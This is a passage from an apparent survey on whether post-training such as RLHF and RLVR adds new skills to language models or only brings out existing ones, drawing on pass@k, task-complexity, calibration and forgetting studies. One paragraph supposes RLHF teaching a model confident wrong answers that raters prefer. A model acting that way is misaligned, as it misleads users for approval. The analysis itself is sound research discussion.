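However, the best prompts included a summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, and writing out an answer from a summary takes much less ability than producing one unaided. A fixed prompt with three human-written examples and no such hints is a fairer test. On the controversial questions, it raised the base model's helpfulness, as graded by GPT-4 on a five-point scale, from 2.21 to 4.00, closing about 70% of the gap to the chat model's 4.78. Lake and colleagues also left out most coding,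 rewriting and summarising tasks, and they note that larger models might behave differently.

### Where a little help stops being enough

A model's accuracy can keep rising beyond 1,000 fine-tuning examples, which suggests that a few examples are not all it needs. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy from 20% to about 32%, and each further gain of the same size would take more additional examples.

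They also repeated the LIMA recipe on Llama 3 8B and compared the result with the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics version 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the LIMA study's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. It favored a chatty, helpful style even when the mathematics was wrong. This undermines the original study more than the power law does, because LIMA's main results were also preference judgments.

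Raghavendra and colleagues' analysis of mistakes supports only part of the hypothesis. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. So a model can learn style from few examples, as Zhou and colleagues said, but improving its accuracy takes more. This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, though, not RLHF. And slow improvement doesn't prove that a model is learning something new, since it may take thousands of examples to make an existing skill reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues themselves say that the models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively".

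Lambert takes the second reading. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an early 2025 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team brings to the first race. The team works on aerodynamics and other systems during the season, and the best teams gain more from this work than from one year's chassis to the next. His language-model example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score on a set of evaluations rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining.

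Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong, although it sounds similar to this view. He agrees that most of the ability comes from pretraining but rejects the idea that bringing it out is a small or stylistic job. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and then do better on a whole range of tests, which he calls far from superficial. He also concedes that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume it appeared in pretraining.

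That is a sensible working rule for a developer, but it is weak evidence for the first claim because it assumes the answer in the doubtful cases. Lambert also counts "mid-training" as post-training, and mid-training includes more text prediction, on high-quality data, near the end of pretraining. The jump from 35 to 48 may partly reflect such training, so we can infer little about RLHF from it.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. They trained only this layer in Llama 2's base models to imitate the token probabilities of the chat version. The trained layer can restyle the output, but it can't change how the earlier layers process the text. They call what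 it learns superficial knowledge.

| Model | Toxicity score | GSM8K accuracy | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.77 | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base with new last layer | 0.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 0.00 | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 0.85 | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base with new last layer | 0.00 | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 0.00 | 32.4% | 71% |

The new layer was enough to remove toxic output and harmful answers to dangerous requests. In mathematics, it recovered a little over half of the improvement. On one problem about a bakery order, the 7B base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new layer, it calculated the three subtotals correctly ($204, $160 and $330) but added them up to $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694.

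Chen and colleagues conclude that mathematics needs deeper changes than safety does. Their results support this for changes made only at the last layer, but don't show that the base model lacked the ability. The bakery answer went wrong at a single digit, and the base model may have given the right digit a probability only slightly lower than the wrong one. Changing only the last layer is also an odd test of whether the base model already had an ability, because in the 7B model that layer has about 131 million weights, over a million times as many as the 100 parameters that closed up to half the gap in the experiments above.

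### Measuring help by the length of a program

All these studies measure help in different units: examples, parameters, inserted words, layers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them into bits. A task T, in their definition, consists of a probability distribution over inputs (such as word problems) and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score on average:

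C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T when it can use a language model with weights θ, which don't count toward its length. A program that solves 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, but with a good language model it might need only a few lines and a prompt. The difference between the lengths without and with the model, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model contains about the task at that score. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that for many complex tasks, a short program is enough to get a high score out of a pretrained model.

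Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Some contain a prompt, others contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model when they run, and others contain a small set of extra weights. A program's length includes its Python script but not standard software libraries.

The programs were very short. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), well over half of which are the script, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photo from a standard image dataset, it reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did little better. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference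 translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

This framework can account for some of the earlier objections. Steady gains from more data no longer contradict the hypothesis, because a higher target score may need a longer program. Training only the last layer is a poor way to get a high score from few bits, so it doesn't show how much adaptation the model needed. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be, or how high the score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They consider any single cutoff arbitrary and instead report the whole curve of score against program length.

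A short program may also be very hard to find. The six-digit combination of a safe fits into 20 bits, but a burglar may need a million tries to find it. The programs that store extra weights for mathematics came from training on 395,000 worked problems, and their length doesn't include any of that training. So a low complexity shows that most of the needed information was in the model, but it doesn't show that the information was easy to extract.

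### What post-training does to program length

The same study compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B and the smaller SmolLM3 3B. The pretrained Olmo needed a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K, and about 3 megabytes for a test of instruction following. SmolLM3's GSM8K score kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits (a little over one kilobyte) made hardly any difference for either model.

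Whether this drop supports the first claim depends on what "ability" means. If being able to do something means that some program of reasonable length gets the model to do it, the drop supports the claim, because the base model could already reach the score with the right program, and post-training moved the contents of that program into the weights. If ability means what a person can get by typing a question, the drop counts against the claim, because no user types 0.6 megabytes of optimised instructions.

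The first reading seems better for the Olmo result, because 0.6 megabytes is tiny compared with a model of 7 billion parameters. It doesn't work for SmolLM3, whose 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A program of 6.2 gigabytes could contain a complete replacement for the model and ignore the original weights, so its success is very weak evidence of what those weights contained.

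Another result fits the first claim less well. Post-training also raised the best score reached with SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. No program in the study, of any length, got the pretrained model to these higher scores. A program that does may still exist, but anyone who attributes the whole gain to elicitation has to explain why none of the methods in the study achieved it.

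Neither result isolates the effect of RLHF. Olmo's post-training included supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, and the post-training data for both models contained training material for these two benchmarks. Some of the drop may therefore come from training on that material.

A related measure is meant to detect teaching directly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy rises with more data whether a model is learning a skill or just learning to show it. It proposes comparing the number of bits needed to encode the training data with a model that learns as it goes to the number needed with the final model. If the first is 10,000 and the second 9,900, training put about 100 bits of useful information into the model. In experiments across several model families, *Bits That Count* (2026) found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude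 less of this information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a few bits from a single example. This strengthens the argument that an ability was already present if little training brings it out, but the measure is still a sliding scale, and cases in the middle require judgement.

### A student who needs to be told the method

Suppose a student knows eight techniques for solving integrals. If someone tells her which one to use, she gets 90% of the problems right. Without that help, she picks one at random and gets about 11% right. Can she solve integrals?

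- **With many attempts**, she nearly always can. If she picks a technique at random each time, 20 tries will include a right answer about 91% of the time. This is the kind of success that pass@k measures, the share of problems with at least one right answer among k samples. But she needs someone else to tell her which of the 20 answers is right.
- By a standard of reliable success, she can't. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sets a minimum probability of solving a problem, in order to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. With a minimum of, say, 80%, she has the ability when told the technique and lacks it otherwise.
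- Lake and colleagues' test depends on what a prompt may contain. "Use integration by parts" works only for the problems where that is the right technique. A different hint for each problem would work, but whoever writes the hints is doing part of the task.
- Task complexity depends on whether there is a short rule for choosing. Each hint takes only 3 bits, enough to pick one of eight techniques, but a list of hints for old problems is useless for new ones. The program has to work on problems nobody has seen. If a one-page guide teaches her to recognise the right technique, she was close to having the ability. If it takes years of practice that nobody can summarise, she wasn't.

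The task-complexity answer is the most useful because it separates two abilities that the question conflates: carrying out a technique and choosing one. She can carry out the techniques but can't choose between them. A course that taught her to choose wouldn't teach her any new techniques, but it would give her an ability she lacked and raise her exam results from 11% towards 90%.

The same distinction helps interpret the language-model experiments. The nudges to Llama 2 could in principle have been problem-specific hints, since the small model chose each word after reading the question. But the fixed prompt with three examples did just as well on GSM8K while giving the same help with every problem, which rules out such hints as the main explanation for the result there. The summaries in Lake and colleagues' best prompts, however, differed for every question, so the close match they produced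 is weaker evidence of what the base model could do.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models whether statements were true, including statements with a "not" in them. A linear classifier trained on the models' internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several of the models still answered badly because their answers didn't use this information, and post-training fixed that. By the standard of task complexity, these models were close to having the ability, since such a classifier needs only a few thousand numbers, although their answers alone would have suggested that they lacked it.

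The student's case suggests a practical test for RLHF. Suppose raters prefer solutions that use the right technique, and the tuned model starts choosing techniques well. If one short instruction, the same for every problem, would have made the base model choose equally well, RLHF changed only its behaviour and the first claim holds. If neither such an instruction nor any other small fixed change would have worked, the model has probably learned to choose techniques, which is a new ability even though it already knew the techniques themselves.

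## Whether reinforcement learning can add a new skill

A base model that already has a skill should show it if given enough attempts. To test whether reinforcement learning adds skills, researchers therefore give a base model and its tuned version the same problems, let each try every problem up to several hundred times, and count the problems each solves at least once. Most of these experiments use RLVR or finished models that have had several kinds of post-training, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

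### One attempt against a hundred

Suppose a benchmark has ten problems, and a base model solves each one in 5% of its attempts. Tuning raises the success rate to 90% on six problems and lowers it to zero on the other four.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single attempt (pass@1) | 5% | 54% |
| Solved at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) | 99% | 60% |
| Solved on all of 8 attempts (consistency at k = 8) | about 0% | 26% |

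If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. The average of the first quantity over all problems is called pass@k, or coverage, and the average of the second is called consistency.

The tuned model has better coverage up to 17 attempts, and the base model has better coverage from 18 on. With one attempt, the tuned model does about ten times better. But at 100 attempts, it solves no problems that the base model can't, and it fails on four that the base model solves. If real tuning always worked like this, the first claim would be right that tuning adds no ability, and wrong only in that it leaves out the loss of some.

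### Base models catch up

Real models often show the same crossing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models with versions tuned by RLVR. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, on six benchmarks ranging from grade-school word problems to AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The study drew 128 to 1,024 answers per problem.

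The tuned models did better at k = 1, but the base models' curves rose faster and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9% at k = 128. On AIME 2024, tuned models that started nearly 30% ahead ended up behind. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. Code and questions about images gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned.

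Yue and colleagues also ran their own training on 2,000 competition problems, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and using no KL penalty:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Unseen problems: pass@1 | Unseen problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
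| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

These numbers are better evidence that coverage doesn't grow than that it shrinks. After 150 steps, coverage on unseen problems has fallen by less than one point, and the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, against the base model's 69.1%. Coverage falls further later in training, but some of that drop may come from overfitting, since between steps 150 and 450 pass@1 rises by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on unseen ones.

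High coverage can also come from lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of its attempts. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. On AIME, it had one for five out of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. The tuned model had one for 23 out of 25 and four out of six, respectively.

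This check makes pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but it was lenient. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as correct, and one of them contains two arithmetic errors. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so the solution isn't a blind guess, but the answer depended on luck. The code results avoid most of this problem because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by accident.

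Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek R1. Its pass@k curve stayed clearly above the base model's throughout. Pass@k can therefore detect a gain in ability, which makes the lack of a gain from RLVR more informative. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current RLVR can do, which is reasonable for the recipes they tested. But these were short runs on small models, so it remains open whether much longer training would exceed that bound.

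### Combining skills that a model already has

Mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new skills because nobody knows exactly what was in a base model's pretraining data. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, avoided this problem by writing biographies of thousands of invented people. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B two separate skills: recalling facts about these people from its weights, and finding facts in a prompt. The test questions required both. To answer one question, the model must give the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall who the partner is and what the partner does.

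Before any reinforcement learning, the models scored as follows on the combined questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Chains of relations seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Training directly on combined questions seems much better until the questions involve an unfamiliar relation. Cheng and colleagues then gave both models reinforcement learning on combined questions, with a program checking the answers. The model that had learned each skill separately nearly doubled its scores at all three levels after training on 12,800 questions, and it still scored well above its pre-reinforcement-learning version when both were given 512 attempts. The model that had trained on combined questions from the start gained little in comparison, and by 32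 attempts its scores before and after reinforcement learning were the same. Models that had learned only one of the two skills also generalised little.

If 512 attempts is the limit of practical reach, this is capability creation in Li and Liu's sense. Cheng and colleagues go further and call the combined skill "functionally absent" before reinforcement learning, but that is hard to reconcile with their own table, where the model that learned the skills separately already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions. Those successes probably explain why reinforcement learning worked, since they gave it something to reward. It did not help the two Qwen models in Qu's experiment, which had mastered each string operation but never solved a chained problem. So for reinforcement learning to work, it seems a model must already have each skill and sometimes combine them by chance.

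It also matters which tasks are rewarded. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to carry out operations on data structures, such as inserting a number into a list. Rewarding single operations made the model better at those but hardly any better at long sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Rewarding whole sequences improved its performance on both. This fits the biography experiment, where the model practiced combined questions during reinforcement learning.

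The number game Countdown shows in more detail what a model learns from reinforcement learning. A player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts.

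In another run, Park and colleagues removed from training every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or a four-number extension of it. The base model could write expressions of these forms, but very rarely did so for a puzzle that called for them, even at 512 times the training budget. After reinforcement learning on the other puzzles, the model learned to use the missing forms correctly. It gained a new skill by learning when to use expressions it could already write.

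Some forms of expression stayed hard for the 1.5B model. It was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by a combination of three, as in A/(B − C/D), compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another. Park and colleagues think the first form is hard because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the division before it has worked out the divisor.

### Training at the edge of what a model can solve

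Ordinary RLVR learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a curriculum around these problems. Each of its three rounds works like this:

1. The model tries every training problem 256 times, and software sorts the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took.
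2. A stronger teacher model writes solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's reach. Ten of these took the model more than 32 attempts, and ten it never solved.
3. The model trains on the 20 solutions and then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on a range of problems that suits its current level.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Cai and colleagues also counted 538 cases in which a starting model failed a benchmark problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so there were also 38 cases in which a model failed a problem it could solve before. The count looks unreliable because it gives 86 unsolved problems at the start for one of the five models,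 while that model's benchmark scores imply about 53.

The teacher's solutions bring in outside information, so the gain doesn't come from reinforcement learning alone. Li and Liu's account predicts that a model needs such information to cross a barrier. Twenty solutions per round provide very little help, though, and can't contain the answers to the test problems. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with mathematics. One starting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already trained on long chains of reasoning, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Such a low score suggests that it had trouble finishing or formatting its answers.

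The average for ordinary RLVR hides large differences between models. On AIME 2024, RLVR extended coverage for Qwen3-8B, raising its pass@256 from 23% to 37%, but reduced it for Llama 3.1 8B, whose pass@256 fell from 53% to 37%.

### Coverage and consistency on agent tasks

Agent tasks might be different, since web pages and books contain few examples of a program calling tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families, with 3 to 35 billion parameters. The three benchmarks were BFCL, where a model calls software functions over several turns; WebShop, where it has to find and buy a product that fits a description; and ACEBench, another test of tool use. Each model tried each task 128 times.

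Base models don't by default use the message format that these benchmarks expect, so Oh and colleagues gave them a simple harness with no solved tasks in it. A prompt lists the tools and explains how to call them, and software extracts the calls from the model's text. In a check on eight base models, six scored zero on BFCL without the harness, and adding it raised the average pass@32 from 15% to 49%. The same short, fixed harness thus revealed abilities in very different models, much as a fixed prompt improved Llama 2's arithmetic.

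Among the largest models of each family, the base models on average overtook their tuned versions in coverage at about 22 attempts. They never did so in consistency, which fell to nearly zero for the base models as k grew. The smallest models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, behaved differently. There the tuned versions stayed ahead in average coverage all the way to 128 attempts. Oh and colleagues explain this by basic skills that the small base models lacked, such as writing well-formed tool calls. Two cases show the contrast:

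| Share of tasks | Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, base → tuned | Ministral 3 3B on BFCL, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on all 128 attempts | 0% → 26.0% | 0% → 4.5% |
| Solved on some attempts | 87.6% → 30.0% | 24.0% → 57.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% → 44.0% | 76.0% → 38.5% |

After tuning, the large model almost always solved or almost always failed most tasks. The small model could solve about half of the tasks that its base model had failed in all 128 attempts, even with the harness's page of instructions. On BFCL, then, post-training gave the small model abilities that repeated attempts and instructions had not brought out.

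To put the effect into one number, Oh and colleagues add up how far coverage still has to climb at each number of attempts below K:

A(K) = (pass@K − pass@1) + (pass@K − pass@2) + … + (pass@K − pass@(K − 1))

This sum equals the average number of failed attempts before the first success, with tasks the model never solves within K attempts counted as zero. The sharpening tax is A(K) for the base model minus A(K) for the tuned one. A second version divides each A(K) by K − 1 and by the failure rate on the first attempt before subtracting. At K = 128, this version was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

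"Tax" is a misleading name for this quantity. A tuned model that solved every task on its first attempt would have A(K) = 0, so it would show a tax on the raw measure despite being better in every respect. Something similar happens on BFCL, where eight of the 14 tuned models solve more tasks than their base models in 128 attempts and still show a positive tax. The results for coverage itself are more mixed than 36 out of 42, with the base model covering more tasks in 26 of the 42 comparisons, nearly all on WebShop and ACEBench.

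Changing the training recipe can avoid some of the lost coverage. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its success on one attempt from 20.7% to 46.5% but cut its coverage at 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made sampling during training more random for puzzles the model kept failing and less random for those it had mastered, success on one attempt rose to 61.1% and coverage fell only to 69.7%.

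### When nobody can retry

Coverage is useful when failed attempts do little harm and there is a way to identify the successful one. A program searching for a mathematical proof meets both conditions if a proof checker checks every attempt. Shopping usually meets neither condition. With one attempt per task, the Gemma base model bought the right product 18% of the time and its tuned version 40%. To benefit from the base model's 88% coverage, a customer would have to let it place up to 128 orders and return the wrong products.

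Suppose two models pay invoices, and the first gets each payment right 90% of the time and the second 99%. Pass@10 is practically 100% for both, but the chance of ten correct payments in a row is 35% for the first and 90% for the second. By the first claim, a model that improves from 90% to 99% has changed its behaviour but gained no ability. That change may still matter more than any new skill to a company deciding whether to let the model pay its bills.

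Greater consistency also has a drawback. The tuned Gemma model never bought the right product on 44% of WebShop tasks, so retrying those tasks would not have helped. A sharpened model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, which may mislead a user who takes five identical answers as a sign that the answer is right.

### What carries over to RLHF

RLHF also can't reward an answer the model never produces, so it has the same limit on discovery. It probably causes the same narrowing too, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SFT and DPO sharpened models' output. If a reward for correctness mostly fails to extend coverage in mathematics, a reward for predicted approval alone is unlikely to do better there.

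The gain at k = 1 carries over less well to RLHF, because RLHF rewards approval and not correctness. In the example with ten problems, a model trained with RLVR might stop solving four problems as a side effect of concentrating on the other six. With RLHF, it could stop solving them because raters preferred confident wrong answers and the reward therefore favored those answers.

The experiments on combining skills don't rule out RLHF adding new skills. The biography model improved because it sometimes combined its two skills and a program identified the result. Raters could do the same wherever they can tell a good combination from a bad one. A reward model's graded scores also provide a training signal even when every answer to a problem is wrong, though whether that signal leads towards correct answers depends on what raters notice.

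Developers usually keep a stronger KL penalty in RLHF. In the exact solution of the objective, if the rewards for a prompt's answers differ by at most R, no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(R/β). Suppose the base model is right 5% of the time on a problem, and raters like the right answers least. With R = 1 and β = 1, the chance of a right answer can't fall below 1.8%, and 100 attempts will still include one at least 84% of the time. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the chance could fall to about 0.0002%, and 100 attempts would almost certainly fail. A strong penalty therefore limits both how much RLHF can reduce coverage and how much new skill it can add.

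This bound holds for the optimum, but training may behave differently. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to their RLVR runs, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. This was one comparison with a very weak penalty, but the result was the opposite of what the formula suggests, so whether the penalty preserves coverage has to be measured.

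A direct test would start from one SFT model, tune one copy with RLHF and another with DPO, and compare all three on problems with checkable answers over several hundred attempts. None of these experiments does that. The post-trained models in the agent study combine SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in undisclosed proportions, and Oh and colleagues leave the comparison of training methods to future work. If the RLHF copy's coverage never rose above the SFT model's at large k, that would strongly support the first claim on those problems. If the RLHF copy stayed ahead at 512 attempts, as the biography model did, RLHF would have added a skill by the same standard.

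## Measured differences between base models and tuned models

Besides coverage, researchers have compared base and tuned models on exam scores, confidence, text prediction, variety and resemblance to human behaviour. Some of these measures stay flat after tuning and others get clearly worse. The first claim, that RLHF changes behaviour and not ability, therefore has to be tested against losses as well as gains.

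### Exam knowledge

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from pretraining.

The comparison controls for format fairly well. Each prompt began with worked examples that showed the base model what an answer should look like. OpenAI left out essays and other free-response questions because its prompts for those required the model to follow instructions, which would have favoured the tuned model.

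The flat average hides a lot of movement. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the typical change was between five and six points. These are some of the larger ones, with the number of questions in each exam:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
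| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |

No single row is strong evidence of a change. The fall in microeconomics is a difference of four questions. If we treat the two scores on each exam as independent samples, none of the 28 changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. Mathematics scores rose on two tests and fell on two others, which also looks more like noise than a pattern. The average change is more reliable. It gives a 25-question competition the same weight as a 1,080-question medical exam, but weighting by number of questions only turns the gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2.

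RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5. It may well have learned the facts but not used them, because a model trained to predict text is likely to repeat common false sayings such as "you can't teach an old dog new tricks". However, OpenAI didn't check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

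### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The InstructGPT project a year earlier had found much larger differences, because it mostly measured what people preferred. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, but this doesn't show that the smaller model knew more. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. A model can make this gain in accuracy by keeping to the information in the text.

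The benchmark losses that led Ouyang and colleagues to mix text prediction back into RLHF were on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense continuations, and on translation from French to English. They called these losses an alignment tax: a drop in performance on tasks people may care about, as the price of making the model behave as they want. The remedy enters the RLHF objective as an extra term:

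γ · E[log π(t)]

Here t is a piece of text from the pretraining data, and γ sets the term's weight. Adding the term removed much of the performance loss without making raters like the answers less. So the loss was at least partly a side effect of what the training left out, not a necessary result of following instructions. The result doesn't show whether GPT-3 had lost the ability to translate or had merely become less inclined to translate in the way the benchmark required.

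### Gains and losses question by question

Both earlier projects reported total scores, which can stay flat even when a model gets different questions right. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tracked individual questions instead. They used 12 benchmarks to compare nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, and counted the questions that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

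Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 got a low to moderate number of questions wrong that their base models had answered correctly, with more of these losses in culture and general knowledge. They improved in mathematics. Training base models on reasoning traces produced similar losses and larger gains in mathematics and logic. These losses were generally smaller in larger models.

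Multiple-choice tests can inflate such counts, because a lucky guess before training followed by an unlucky one afterward looks like forgetting. If each question has k options and a model's accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues calculate that share before training, multiply it by the share of wrong answers after training, and subtract the result from the raw count.

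This correction is probably too small. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest, and training doesn't change which ones it knows. Its accuracy is 70% before and after. Guessing alone will turn 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of the questions from right to wrong, but the formula subtracts only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. The remaining 4.5% would count as forgetting although the model forgot nothing. This happens because the formula treats the questions a model guesses before and after training as unrelated, when they are likely to be mostly the same.

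Some of the measured losses were also due to answer format. Certain models trained on code answered with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still have the knowledge to answer a question it newly gets wrong, and that much of the gain may come from better use of existing knowledge. They tested finished releases, so their results cover whole stages of post-training and can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

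### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this ideal. Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so its expected calibration error is 0.05.

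Calibration error measures the gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are correct. OpenAI measured it for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The error was much higher after post-training, rising from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074, although GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how tuning can make a model overconfident without any loss of knowledge. Suppose a base model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time. The reward model scores A 0.85 points higher than B. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.85/0.5), or about 5.5. This raises the probability of A to 93%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

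If this is the problem, it should be easy to undo. A language model computes a score for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by the same number, called the temperature, makes the probabilities more even if that number is above 1, and it doesn't change which option is most likely. In the example, a temperature of 3 brings 93% back to 70%.

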